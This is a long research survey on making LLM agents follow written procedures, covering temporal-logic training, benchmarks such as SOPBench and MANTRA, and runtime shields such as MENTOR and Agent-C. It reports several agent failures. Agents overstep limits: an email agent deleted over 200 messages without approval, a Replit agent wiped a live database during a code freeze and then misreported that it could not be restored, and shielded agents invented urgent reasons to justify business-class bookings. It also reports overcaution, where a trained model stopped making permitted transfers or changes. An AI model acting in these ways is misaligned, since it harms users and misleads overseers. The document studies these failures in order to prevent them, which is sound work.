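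The main gap is that no experiment, including those in the appendices, separates the compliance score from the other two parts of the reward. Elkoussy and Perez also did not train a version on correct answers alone. The reward for closeness to the reference trace already favors the right calls in the right order, so it might have produced much of the gain without any temporal rules. The answer part also gives a small reward for correct formatting, which may account for some of the jump in accuracy. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) makes a more general point about reinforcement learning with temporal logic: the fact that a policy satisfies a formula doesn't show which of the formula's clauses shaped it. The published tables also omit the trained model's pass rate by layer, so it is unclear how much its ordering improved, as opposed to its call counts or arguments.

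Every task also spelled out its procedure in the prompt. The model got better at following instructions in its prompt, and most tests involved only a few tool calls. It did not have to remember a rule from much earlier in a long conversation, or follow one that nobody had repeated.

The obligations were mainly ordering rules, along with branches and counts. A rule could forbid a tool for the whole run, but none of the six layers covers a ban that starts partway through. The language can test whether something happens "within k steps", but no layer uses that test, and Elkoussy and Perez list timing among the things their schema leaves out. The result comes from one training run of one small model with artificial tools. In a real company, someone who knows the procedure would have to write the rules, because there would be no generator to derive them.

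### Later experiments with the missing comparisons

A direct replication of AgentLTL is hard to find, but other researchers have trained language models on similar rules with better controls. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), published the same month, compared training on task success alone with training that also penalises forbidden steps. The simulated tasks in system administration and customer service had rules such as "verify a precondition before acting", "read before you mutate" (look at data before changing it) and "do not repeat a request that was just refused". These rules don't affect whether the task succeeds.

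Agents trained only on success learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. With the penalties, almost all runs were free of violations and task success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Both groups practised the same tasks, so practice alone can't explain the difference. The penalty applies only to the words of the offending call, so good steps in the same run aren't penalized for it. Like a reward machine, the rule engine evaluates the next action based on what has happened so far.

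The penalty was not enough on its own. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success, the agents stopped attempting the task, and task success fell to zero in every training run. The full method also rewards the required step, such as the check, and starts with a few scripted examples of correct behaviour. Without these additions, the agents did not reliably learn both to succeed and to keep the rules. Li and Shi also advise against penalising the absence of an action, so their method suits rules such as "check first" much better than "answer the complaint eventually".

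In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their system divides a programming task into stages, each with conditions that must hold before and after it, and rewards the agent for completing each stage as well as for solving the task. Lean (a language for computer-checked proofs), Python code and a language model judge check the conditions. An agent might rerun the same test to convince the judge that it had kept trying, so another checker penalises repeated commands. Averaged across three benchmarks, the trained models solved 9.9 percentage points more tasks than the originals. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often agents skip a required stage.

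*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) provides the cleanest test of what the rules themselves contribute. Yu trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on AgentDojo tasks, in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. A program checked each call against written rules, such as a ban on paying anyone whom the user had not named and who did not appear in the account history. The main comparisons used the same preferred runs and differed only in the rejected ones.

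| Rejected runs used in training | Test runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| no training | 37.2% |
| failures without a breach | 31.9% |
| any failures (55% with a breach) | 20.2% |
| runs with a breach, cut off at the forbidden call | 10.3% |

The trained model committed fewer breaches when the rejected runs contained more of them. The gain partly carried over to office tasks that Yu had left out of training, where the share of runs with a breach fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Yu repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model used for AgentLTL's results. The share of runs with a breach fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

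Some of this compliance came from avoiding transfers, even when the rules allowed them. After training, the 8B model's permitted transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The safe training runs contained no legitimate transfers, so the model had no examples of when a transfer was acceptable. Yu argues that training data must show a restricted action in both permitted and forbidden situations, but adds that even this is not always enough.

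The most extreme case came from simulated airline conversations in which the customer had to confirm each booking change separately. After training on filtered examples, the model solved 40% of the test tasks, but 46.8% of the changes it made broke a rule. After further training on preferences, it made no changes in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, presumably those in which the booking should have been left alone.

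## SOPBench: testing whether agents make the required checks first

A test that looks only at the outcome can't show whether an agent followed the procedure. SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks for AI agents, also checks the steps along the way. SOP stands for standard operating procedure, the written instructions that tell staff what to check before they act. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in March 2025 in *AgentOrca*, with 663 tasks set in a bank, a vehicle licensing office, a library, a health insurer and an online shop. Their June revision, renamed *SOPBench* (2025), covers seven service domains and more than 900 tasks.

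### Two copies of the same bank

In the March version, each task is one customer request that a single tool can fulfil, such as transferring money. The agent's prompt lists the tools and, in plain English, the conditions for using each one. The agent's tools don't enforce these conditions, so the agent can transfer money that the customer doesn't have. A second copy of the system has the same tools and the same starting database, but its code checks every condition before carrying out an action.

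The agent passes only if it takes no action that the second copy would have refused, its final database matches the second copy's, and its trace contains the required checks, in a permitted order, before the action. For the last requirement, Li and colleagues build a graph that links each action to the checks it depends on. Some checks have their own prerequisites, such as logging the customer in before looking up the balance.

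The bank allows a transfer only if both customers have accounts, the sender has logged in and given an administrator password, and the sender's balance is larger than the amount. Suppose Ana has $500 and asks to send Ben $200. The agent confirms both accounts, logs Ana in and verifies the password. It then guesses that Ana has enough money and makes the transfer without looking up the balance. The guess is right, so the second copy permits the transfer too, and both databases show $300 for Ana. The agent still fails because it broke the ordering rule ¬transfer W balance_checked.

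| Requirement | Agent checks, Ana has $500 | Agent guesses, Ana has $500 | Agent guesses, Ana has $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| action permitted | yes | yes | no |
| databases match | yes | yes | no |
| required checks in trace | yes | no | no |
| result | pass | fail | fail |

Some checks leave no record in the trace. For example, the bank limits the size of deposits, and an agent needs no tool to compare a deposit with the limit. The second copy would reject a deposit over the limit, but if the deposit is within it, the trace doesn't show whether the agent made the comparison.

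To produce the tasks, Li and colleagues varied which conditions were true. For example, booking a driving test requires that the customer is old enough, is eligible and has chosen a free slot. In one task all three conditions are true, and in others one is false. GPT-4o wrote a matching request and database for each combination, and software ran the result to confirm the expected outcome. An agent that refuses every request therefore fails the tasks in which the action is allowed. The paper defines the graph check for actions the agent takes, so it is unclear how the check treats an agent that correctly refuses a transfer without having looked up the balance.

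### Pass rates and common errors

Seven models attempted all 663 tasks once. In one setting, they saw every tool and rule in the domain. In the other, they saw only the requested tool, the tools for its checks, and the rules for both.

| Model | All tools and rules | Only the relevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.7% | 69.7% |
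| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.6% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.1% | 52.8% |

Much of the difficulty apparently lay in finding the relevant rules in a long prompt. The shorter list may also reveal part of the answer, because the agent has to use most of the tools on it.

Two of the three models trained to reason at length before acting did better than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tested them only on the 130 healthcare tasks because of the cost. OpenAI's o1 passed 91.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed 83.1%, while GPT-4o passed 73.9%. DeepSeek-R1 passed 54.7%, perhaps because it often wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. In the larger June version, which tested 18 models, the reasoning model o4-mini-high also did well, while Li and colleagues reported pass rates of 30% to 50% for other strong models.

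These models are now old. Anand and colleagues report that in October 2026 tests for the MENTOR paper, the open model Qwen3.6 27B, running without a shield, passed all five attempts on 82% of 51 bank tasks and 87% of 39 healthcare tasks. That standard is stricter than the single attempt used in 2025, but the newer test included only some of the tasks.

The most common error in the March results was a breach of the routine, such as a missing check. Wrong decisions about whether an action was allowed came second, and database mismatches third. Agents seldom made mistakes in the tool calls themselves. For every model except GPT-4o, the pass rate fell as the number of conditions on an action grew. The number of conditions doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the library has the fewest per action, about two on average, and both Gemini models in the table passed only 27% of its tasks.

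An action may depend on a single condition, on all of several conditions, on any one of several, or on a series of checks made in a fixed order. Li and colleagues group their results by the number of conditions, not by how the conditions combine, so the results don't show whether a fixed order is harder to follow than a list the agent can work through in any order.

In a separate healthcare test, pass rates fell when GPT-4o played a customer who kept arguing for forbidden actions. The rate fell from 82% to 53% for the agent based on GPT-4o, and from 51% to 26% for the one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

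### When a test accepts the wrong run

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) developed a different benchmark at Amazon called SOP-Bench, with a hyphen. Its February 2026 version has 2,411 tasks in 12 business domains, from patient intake to aircraft inspection. Experts drafted the procedures, a language model generated the tools and data, and experts reviewed the results. Among agents that write out their reasoning between tool calls, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet 63.3%.

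In October 2026, Anand and colleagues reported that the scorer accepts some incorrect runs. In the patient intake tasks, an agent must look up facts such as whether the patient's insurance is valid, then enter the results into a tool that registers the patient. The simulated tool ignores what the agent enters and returns the correct stored answer for that patient. The scorer checks only the tools' outputs, so an agent can look up the insurance, enter a different status, and still pass.

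Anand and colleagues ran 35 of these tasks five times each without a shield. Of the runs that the scorer passed, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that didn't match the lookup results, so at most a third of Qwen3's passes were genuine. The experts at Amazon had validated the generated code by running it, but testing a tool with correct inputs can't reveal that it ignores them, because it gives the right answer either way.

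So a valid test of an ordering rule has to establish that the agent made the check first, that the check concerned the right customer or item, and that the agent acted on the result. SOPBench tests the last of these fairly well, because its second copy refuses a transfer that Ana can't afford even if the agent has looked up the balance. It may be weaker at testing whether the check concerned the right customer or item. The March paper writes the trace for the graph check as a list of tools without their arguments. If the software does the same, looking up the wrong customer's balance would count as the required check.

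A test can also fail runs that followed the rules, as AgentLTL's benchmark may do when an agent harmlessly swaps two calls. SOPBench allows some variation. An agent can use either of two tools to find out what a customer owes on a credit card, and the graph fixes the order of two checks only if one depends on the other. Wrong answer keys can also cause a test to fail correct runs. Princeton University warns on a page about *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies.

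### MANTRA: checking the tests with a solver

People wrote SOPBench's tools and conditions by hand, which would take a lot of work for a long manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write both the tasks and the grading rules, and uses a solver to look for mistakes.

The system divides a manual into passages, links those that refer to each other, and picks a group of linked passages. A language model, GPT-5.4 in the experiments, turns the group into a concrete task and writes checks for the agent's trace. The main example is a manual for buying office equipment. If an item is in stock, the agent assigns a warehouse worker to fetch it. If not, the agent has to search an older ordering portal before it creates a purchase order. When the request is for a monitor that is in stock, the checks should require the agent to look at the inventory before assigning a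 worker, and forbid it from creating a purchase order.

The model writes a second description of the same passages, called a world model, without relying on the checks. The world model lists what must be true before the agent uses each tool and what changes afterwards. For instance, a purchase order requires the item to be out of stock and the agent to have searched the portal.

Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the two descriptions. Suppose the first draft of the checks leaves out the ban on purchase orders. Z3 finds a trace in which the agent looks at the inventory, assigns a worker and creates a purchase order. This trace passes every check but violates the world model, because the monitor is in stock. A language model decides which description is wrong and proposes a correction, such as adding the missing ban. Z3 then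 searches again.

Z3 also searches for traces that the world model allows but that fail exactly one check. If a check required a search of the old portal even for items in stock, Z3 would find such a trace, and the language model could remove the check. Tasks that still have conflicts after five rounds go to a person or are left out.

The benchmark contains 285 of 703 candidate tasks. They cover six domains, including airline cabin safety, retail and telecoms, with manuals of up to 16,644 words. Anand and colleagues read every task that passed the automatic comparison and removed a few, for example because a check required exact wording. Two descriptions by the same language model could contain the same misreading of the manual, and Z3 would then find no conflict. The researchers found no such case. Z3 searched only traces of up to 16 calls, so it could also miss conflicts that appear only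 in longer runs.

The comparison is also less useful for duties, because the world model specifies when the agent may use a tool but can't require the agent to use one. If the checks don't require someone to fetch the monitor, a trace in which nobody does so violates nothing, and Z3 reports no conflict. If the checks include this duty, Z3 may flag it as too strict, because the world model also allows the agent to do nothing. The language model then has to decide whether to keep the duty. The solver therefore tests the safety part of the rules, while the liveness part depends on the language model and the people who read the tasks.

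Omissions were also the main way agents failed. Six models attempted each task five times, and 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a missing call, either one the task required or one that had to come before or after another call. This figure includes calls made with the wrong arguments, since a check counts a call as present only if its arguments match. Weaker models also tended to change data before looking anything up. Qwen3.6 never did this in the airline and retail tasks, where it performed best.

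### Obligations the benchmarks leave out

SOPBench mainly tests ordering rules. Each task has one request, and the conditions concern what must be true when the agent acts, so the agent's actions rarely create a duty or a ban for later. The standard test has no confirmation rules because, as in AgentDojo, the customer sends only one message. The administrator password is the closest equivalent, but it authorises the customer to use certain services and doesn't approve a particular transfer.

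MANTRA's checks can express more. One form is an ordering rule, which requires a call, if it occurs, to come after another. A variant forbids a call after another one, which can express a standing prohibition such as "no refunds after the account closes". A third form, like AgentLTL's Before test, requires both calls to occur in a given order. This can represent a response duty if the task is certain to trigger that duty. But every event in a check has to be a tool call, so a complaint that arrives as a message during the run can't trigger a duty, and a customer's spoken or written "yes" can't satisfy a confirmation rule.

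MANTRA doesn't check deadlines, whether measured in steps or hours. Most of its tasks also take only a few calls, with the manual supplied at the start, so they don't test whether an agent still follows a rule after a long stretch of other work.

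## MENTOR: blocking wrong steps and pointing to the next one

The main alternative to training is a shield, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, checks each proposed tool call against the rules, and blocks those that would break them. Shields were first used in reinforcement learning, to overrule the actions of trained policies. Blocking alone does little to help language model agents that leave steps out, which was the main way agents failed in the MANTRA tests. MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore also suggests a call that would move the task forward.

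### From a travel manual to formulas

Their running example is the business-trip manual mentioned earlier, which requires a distance check before any booking and forbids short flights, meaning those under 500 km. It also allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The rules on distance checks and short flights become:

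¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance

G(short_distance → G ¬book_flight)

The duty to finish with a confirmed booking is F(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed). The employee's request creates this duty, which stays open through any failed attempts until a booking succeeds. If the manual lets the agent give up when every seat is sold, the formula has to include that exception, as in F(confirmed ∨ sold_out).

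MENTOR applies the formulas to each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal, and finding that one route is short doesn't rule out flights on the others.

The business-class rule concerns an argument of the call, which could be any text. MENTOR writes the rule as a separate constraint that allows the class "business" only if the trace already establishes an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. When the proposed values fail, Z3, the solver that MANTRA also uses, can search for permitted ones. Here it finds the same flight in economy. Without a shield, agents often responded to a rejected business-class booking by inventing an urgent reason.

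Claude Opus 5 translates the manual in a loop with three roles. A translator writes the formulas and constraints. An evaluator uses the manual to write test traces and marks each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program then compares these marks with the formulas' results on the same traces. The translator can fix a disagreement or argue that the evaluator misread the manual, and an orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements. The company does this once per manual and reuses the result for every task.

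### A game against the environment

The formulas judge complete traces, but a shield has to decide about a call before it runs. The outcome also depends on things the agent doesn't control, such as how far apart the cities are and whether a booking succeeds. MENTOR therefore turns the formulas into a game on a finite graph. The agent chooses a call, and the environment chooses the result. Each position records what the rules still require, much like the remaining formula in TRAC. Before any run starts, an algorithm marks the calls at each position:

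| Position | Unsafe calls | Calls that make progress |
|---|---|---|
| start | book train, book flight, stop | check distance |
| distance is under 500 km | book flight, stop | book train |
| distance is 500 km or more | stop | book train, book flight |
| long trip confirmed | none | stop |

A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. This definition settles the case that TRAC leaves undecided, in which an account closes while the shop still owes a refund. In the game, closing the account leads to a position from which the agent can't comply, so the call is unsafe until the agent has issued the refund.

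The game also accounts for unfavourable results. Suppose the travel agent holds a train seat and could release it before checking the distance. If the trip turns out to be long, the agent can still book a flight. If it turns out to be short and there are no other trains, the agent can't complete the task legally. Releasing the seat is a losing move because the environment may choose the short distance.

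In the Toronto example, the shield blocks two attempts to book before the distance check. The check returns 700 km, which permits a flight. The shield then blocks the business-class booking and suggests economy. Once the economy booking goes through, the agent may stop. The shield also allows safe calls that make no progress, such as a second distance check, so the agent can decide when to fulfil its duties.

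Agents end a run by making a call, so the shield can enforce a response duty by blocking that call while the duty is open. This doesn't set a deadline, and the block can lapse. In the MANTRA tests, where each run was limited to 40 calls, the shield let agents stop after 25 whether or not they had finished. In the bank and healthcare tests from SOPBench, the block stayed in place for all 200 calls allowed.

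### Text feedback and changed probabilities

Before the run, a language model acting as labeller turns the request into a structured event with the origin, destination, class and urgency. During the run, it labels each tool result written in ordinary language. The rest of the checking is deterministic.

MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. One is the prompt shield, which returns text. When it blocks a train booking, the agent receives the relevant sentence from the manual and a suggested call, here the distance check with both cities filled in. After a permitted call, the shield adds a reminder of any open duties. The shield works with any model, including one available only through its provider's interface.

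The token shield changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next token, a small unit of text. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names. On a short trip, it can't remove "book", because the agent may still book a train, but it can remove "flight" after "book". It also adds a bonus to tokens that begin a call that makes progress. The bonus starts at 0.5 and grows by 0.5 with each step the agent takes without making that call.

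Suppose the distance is 700 km and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "check", 0.2 to "book" and 0.1 to "stop". The shield sets "stop" to zero and adds a bonus of 0.5 to "book", raising it to 0.7. After rescaling, "check" and "book" each have a probability of 0.5. If the agent checks the distance again and the model's own probabilities stay the same, the bonus rises to 1. "Book" then gets 1.2 out of a total of 1.9, for a probability of about 0.63.

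The shield still checks the finished call, because arguments that are each acceptable alone may break a rule in combination. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and must be adapted to each model's tool-call format.

### Results on repeated runs

The main measure is Pass^5, the probability that all five runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs on every task would score only about 33% (0.8⁵).

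The bank and healthcare tasks produced the largest gains:

| Agent | Bank: no shield | Bank: text | Bank: tokens | Healthcare: no shield | Healthcare: text | Healthcare: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |

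With text feedback, the three small models came close to Qwen3.6, which already followed most of the rules without help. The gains were more modest for two small proprietary models on four sets of MANTRA tasks:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Office operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Treating patients in a game | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
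| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Haiku's three-point gain on the retail tasks is smaller than the standard error of about six points. On the airline tasks, its average success rate stayed at 67%, but the shield made it more consistent, and it succeeded in all five runs on more tasks. Anand and colleagues didn't test any frontier models as agents.

Some of the paper's figures disagree. Without a shield, Qwen3.6 scores 21% on the retail tasks in the main results but 39% in an appendix table. Its score with text feedback is 40%, so the shield's benefit in that case is unclear.

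Llama 3.1 did better with the token shield, which changes probabilities, than with the text shield on all four sets of MANTRA tasks. In one comparison on the patient tasks, which used the same labeller for both shields, Llama scored 42% with the token shield and 9% with the text shield. In one of these tasks, the agent had to check the food inventory before treating a patient with low magnesium. When it tried to give the patient milk, the text shield blocked the call and suggested checking the inventory. The agent ignored the suggestion, tried to give milk again and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

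Anand and colleagues say text works best for stronger agents, which can act on the feedback. But the same Llama model did much better with text than with changed probabilities on the bank and healthcare tasks, so the agent's strength can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the suggestion matters

The study compared MENTOR with three other systems on the MANTRA tasks. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, Progent uses a language model to update its rules during the run, and DynaGuard uses one to judge each call. All three can leave an agent stuck. On a business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, and 5 runs ended without any flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation for each one.

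Progent had difficulty with rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions. In the office tasks, an agent may install software only after certain checks, so the same call has to change from forbidden to allowed. This change happened once across all runs of those tasks.

AgentSpec, which can read the history, sometimes beat MENTOR. For Qwen3.6 on office tasks, its Pass^5 was 77%, compared with 70% for MENTOR. A capable agent may need less guidance after a refusal. However, AgentLTL's warnings, which also block calls without suggesting a replacement, lowered accuracy for five of seven models.

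*LEANGUARD* (November 2026) tests feedback from a shield more directly. On customer service tasks, five Qwen models without the shield made at least 33 calls that its policy forbids. With the shield, no forbidden calls went through. Four of the five models completed more tasks when a refusal included the broken rule and a hint than when it gave no explanation. Task success with the shield didn't differ significantly from task success without it.

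### Bad translations and bad labels

A set of formulas that agrees with every test trace may still misstate the manual, because the evaluator may have missed a case or misread the same passage that the translator misread. Anand and colleagues don't claim the translation is correct. They tried five models as translators and scored the resulting shields by Pass^3, the same measure with three runs. On the office tasks, Qwen3 reached 64% with rules from Claude Opus 5, 68% with rules from GPT-5.5 and 34% with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. On the retail tasks, the Sonnet rules gave Qwen3 its best score, 46%. A company would have to test the rules translated from its own manual and have people who know the manual check them.

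Labelling errors can do more damage. Qwen3 reached a Pass^3 of 80% on the patient tasks with GPT-4.1 as labeller, but 7% or less with any of five unmodified open models. Without a shield, the same agent had passed all five runs on 33% of these tasks, so a shield with a poor labeller was much worse than no shield. The choice of labeller made little difference on the retail tasks.

Anand and colleagues showed that a small model can learn the job by training Qwen3-4B on labels from GPT-4.1 and testing it on groups of tasks left out of its training. In most cases its results were close to GPT-4.1's, although it did worse on the patient tasks. GPT-4.1 cost at most 1.2 cents per task, so a company has little financial reason to use a weak labeller.

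MENTOR checks only tool calls. Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for tasks that involve interacting with people. It can't check whether an agent gave a customer the right explanation or whether the customer's reply counts as approval, so it can't check most confirmation rules.

### Agent-C: choosing another call during generation

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Agent-C, which enforces before-and-after rules while the model is writing a tool call. For example, an agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The rules can also refer to the shop's database, so Agent-C can check that a refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card even if the trace doesn't show how the customer paid.

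After the model writes a call, Agent-C uses Z3 to check whether at least one continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, an open model goes back to the start of the call and writes another. For a closed model, Agent-C has to discard the whole output and prompt the model again. The Z3 test allows a call even if compliance depends on favorable events in the environment. A game-based test is stricter because it doesn't assume those events will happen.

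On τ-bench, every run with Agent-C followed the formal rules. This is what its soundness proof predicts, so the task results are more informative. They count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Agent | Retail: no shield | Retail: Agent-C | Airline: no shield | Airline: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
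| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the rules in 23.5% of runs and completed the harmful request in 29.4%. With Agent-C, it never completed the harmful request. Agent-C also slowed ordinary tasks, which took Qwen3 32B an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without a shield.

Agent-C is weaker at enforcing duties. A rule can require an agent to close every file it opens, but if the agent stops early under Agent-C, the run ends with an error and the file stays open. MENTOR would block the request to stop and suggest closing the file.

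Kamath and colleagues add a tool that records customer confirmation in the trace, so that Agent-C can require this record before a booking change. But if the agent records an approval that the customer never gave, the trace still satisfies the formula and Agent-C allows the change.

### PolicyGuide: following a conversation

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a language model to follow the conversation as well as the tool calls. GPT-5.4 first converts a policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault and obtaining consent. A separate model then checks progress after each customer message and points the agent to the first step it hasn't completed.

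The MENTOR paper proves that a perfect checker guarantees a valid procedure only if it examines every point at which an agent could first go wrong. In phone support, the first mistake may be telling the customer to change a setting before anyone has diagnosed the fault, and a shield that reads only tool calls would miss it.

With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, the average Pass^4 across three domains rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecoms, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The retail score barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61. More than half of the requirements in the telecoms policy concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two domains.

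Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt helped only a little. On a smaller set of telecoms tasks, the agent scored 0.25 without help, 0.33 with the graph in its prompt, 0.35 with a checker that read the original policy, and 0.68 with a checker that used the graph. Tracking progress outside the agent and giving the checker an explicit procedure both seem to matter.

PolicyGuide advises more than it enforces. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message but allows the same change if it is immediately repeated. Its judgments can also be wrong, and it costs about 40 cents per conversation. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on it alone for high-stakes actions.

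### LogicGuard: rules learned from failures

MENTOR, Agent-C and PolicyGuide all start from a written policy. In contrast, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LOGICGUARD*, have a language model read past runs and write new LTL rules that would have prevented the mistakes. A typical rule, from Minecraft, is

G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe),

which stops the agent from making a second pickaxe.

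On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. The system wrote rules for failed tasks and retried them up to twice. Extra attempts may account for part of the gain, since there is no comparison with retrying without the rules. In Minecraft, the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, based on five runs for each method. The share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

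These rules are lessons about what works. LogicGuard removes a rule if the agent runs into it too often, which is sensible if the rule is a mistaken shortcut. This would not work for a company's ban on refunds after an account closes, because an agent could remove the ban by repeatedly trying to break it.

### What a shield adds to training, and what it cannot replace

A shield is often the only option for a company that buys access to a model. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this point about military staff work, where vendors supply the models and update them on their own schedule. A company can edit a rule in a shield without retraining anything, and the new rule applies from the next run. The shield also keeps its own record of events, so a ban stays in force even if the agent no longer has it in memory.

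A shield can block every forbidden call if its rules and labels are correct, while training only makes such calls less likely. The model trained with Yu's best method still broke a rule in about one test run in ten.

But a shield doesn't change the model's tendencies. The agent may try the same forbidden call again, or succeed in making it through a tool that the shield doesn't cover. Training can affect everything the model writes, including its messages to customers. It may also help in situations that nobody has described in a formula, although the experiments on AgentLTL tested this only with similar procedures.

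Training can also help an agent plan. A shield that checks one call at a time may catch a problem late. In an example in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a plan for a security team lacks a required approval, but a runtime check catches this only at the final step, after the agent has done all the other work. CaMeLoT checks the plan before execution starts. An agent that had learned the procedure could include the approval in its plan.

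None of these papers compares a shielded agent with one trained on the same rules. The two methods could also be combined, since a shield's log of blocked calls and their replacements resembles the pairs of good and bad runs that Yu used for training. But if an agent trains with the shield on and its reward depends only on the final result, a blocked call barely lowers its reward. The agent could learn to rely on the shield's corrections and then break the rules when it runs without the shield.

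## The deleted inbox: the rule to ask before acting

A shield that reads only tool calls can't check most confirmation rules, because a person's approval usually arrives as a message. The runaway inbox agent that *VIGIL* mentions broke such a rule in February 2026, in the inbox of someone who works on AI safety.

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenClaw, an agent that handles email and calendars, had behaved well for weeks on her small test inbox, so she connected her main one. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders it to stop by instant message. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a post of 23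 February in which she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. But a promise in a chat doesn't change the model, and it has no effect once it drops out of the context.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed compaction, as Ahmed reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). Compaction replaces the earlier part of an agent's context with a shorter summary. Yue said that the main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the instruction to wait was lost as a result. The screenshots can't confirm this, because agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context.

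In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. The freeze was a standing prohibition that began partway through the work, whereas Yue's ban applied from the first step and would have ended once the agent got approval. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if the agent breaks the rule.

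### How one yes can permit every deletion

The basic confirmation rule, ¬delete W approved, would have caught Yue's agent, which never had any approval. It is too weak once the person has approved something. Suppose the owner of an inbox approves the deletion of one newsletter:

| Step | Event | ¬delete W approved | One approval for one named deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | owner approves deleting the newsletter | satisfied | undecided |
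| 2 | agent deletes the newsletter | satisfied | undecided |
| 3 | agent deletes a contract | satisfied | violated |

After step 1, the agent could empty the inbox without breaking the basic rule. Requiring a new approval after each deletion would catch step 3, but the agent could still use the newsletter's approval to delete the contract at step 2. An approval therefore has to belong to one complete action *a*, meaning the tool and all its arguments. The stricter rule has three parts:

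- ¬do(a) W yes(a): the agent doesn't perform the action until the person approves it.
- G(do(a) → N(¬do(a) W yes(a))): performing the action uses up the approval. N is the weak "next".
- G(void(a) → (¬do(a) W yes(a))): the approval lapses if the person withdraws it, or if a fact it depended on changes.

A monitor for this rule needs only three states per action: "must ask", "may act once" and "rule broken". The user's approval moves the monitor from "must ask" to "may act once". It returns to "must ask" when the agent performs the action, the user withdraws approval or a relevant change occurs. If the agent acts while the monitor is in "must ask", the monitor moves to "rule broken" and stays there. The rule is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it by blocking calls that would perform the action while the monitor is in "must ask".

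A filter that looks only at the tool call can't determine whether the action stems from a user's request. *Same Action, Different Justification* tests this with pairs of identical irreversible actions, only one of which does. Keyword filters distinguished the two actions in 0% of the pairs.

The hard part is deciding when yes(a) is true. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* tells developers to count only direct instructions from the user as permission, not text in web pages, emails or tool results. Even a yes from the user can be unclear. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had models carry out tasks and answered their questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." Models then made the proposed call in 117 of the 120 cases where they had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third of the cases where they had asked a timing question, such as "now or after the meeting?",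 which a yes doesn't answer.

### An approval that expires when the facts change

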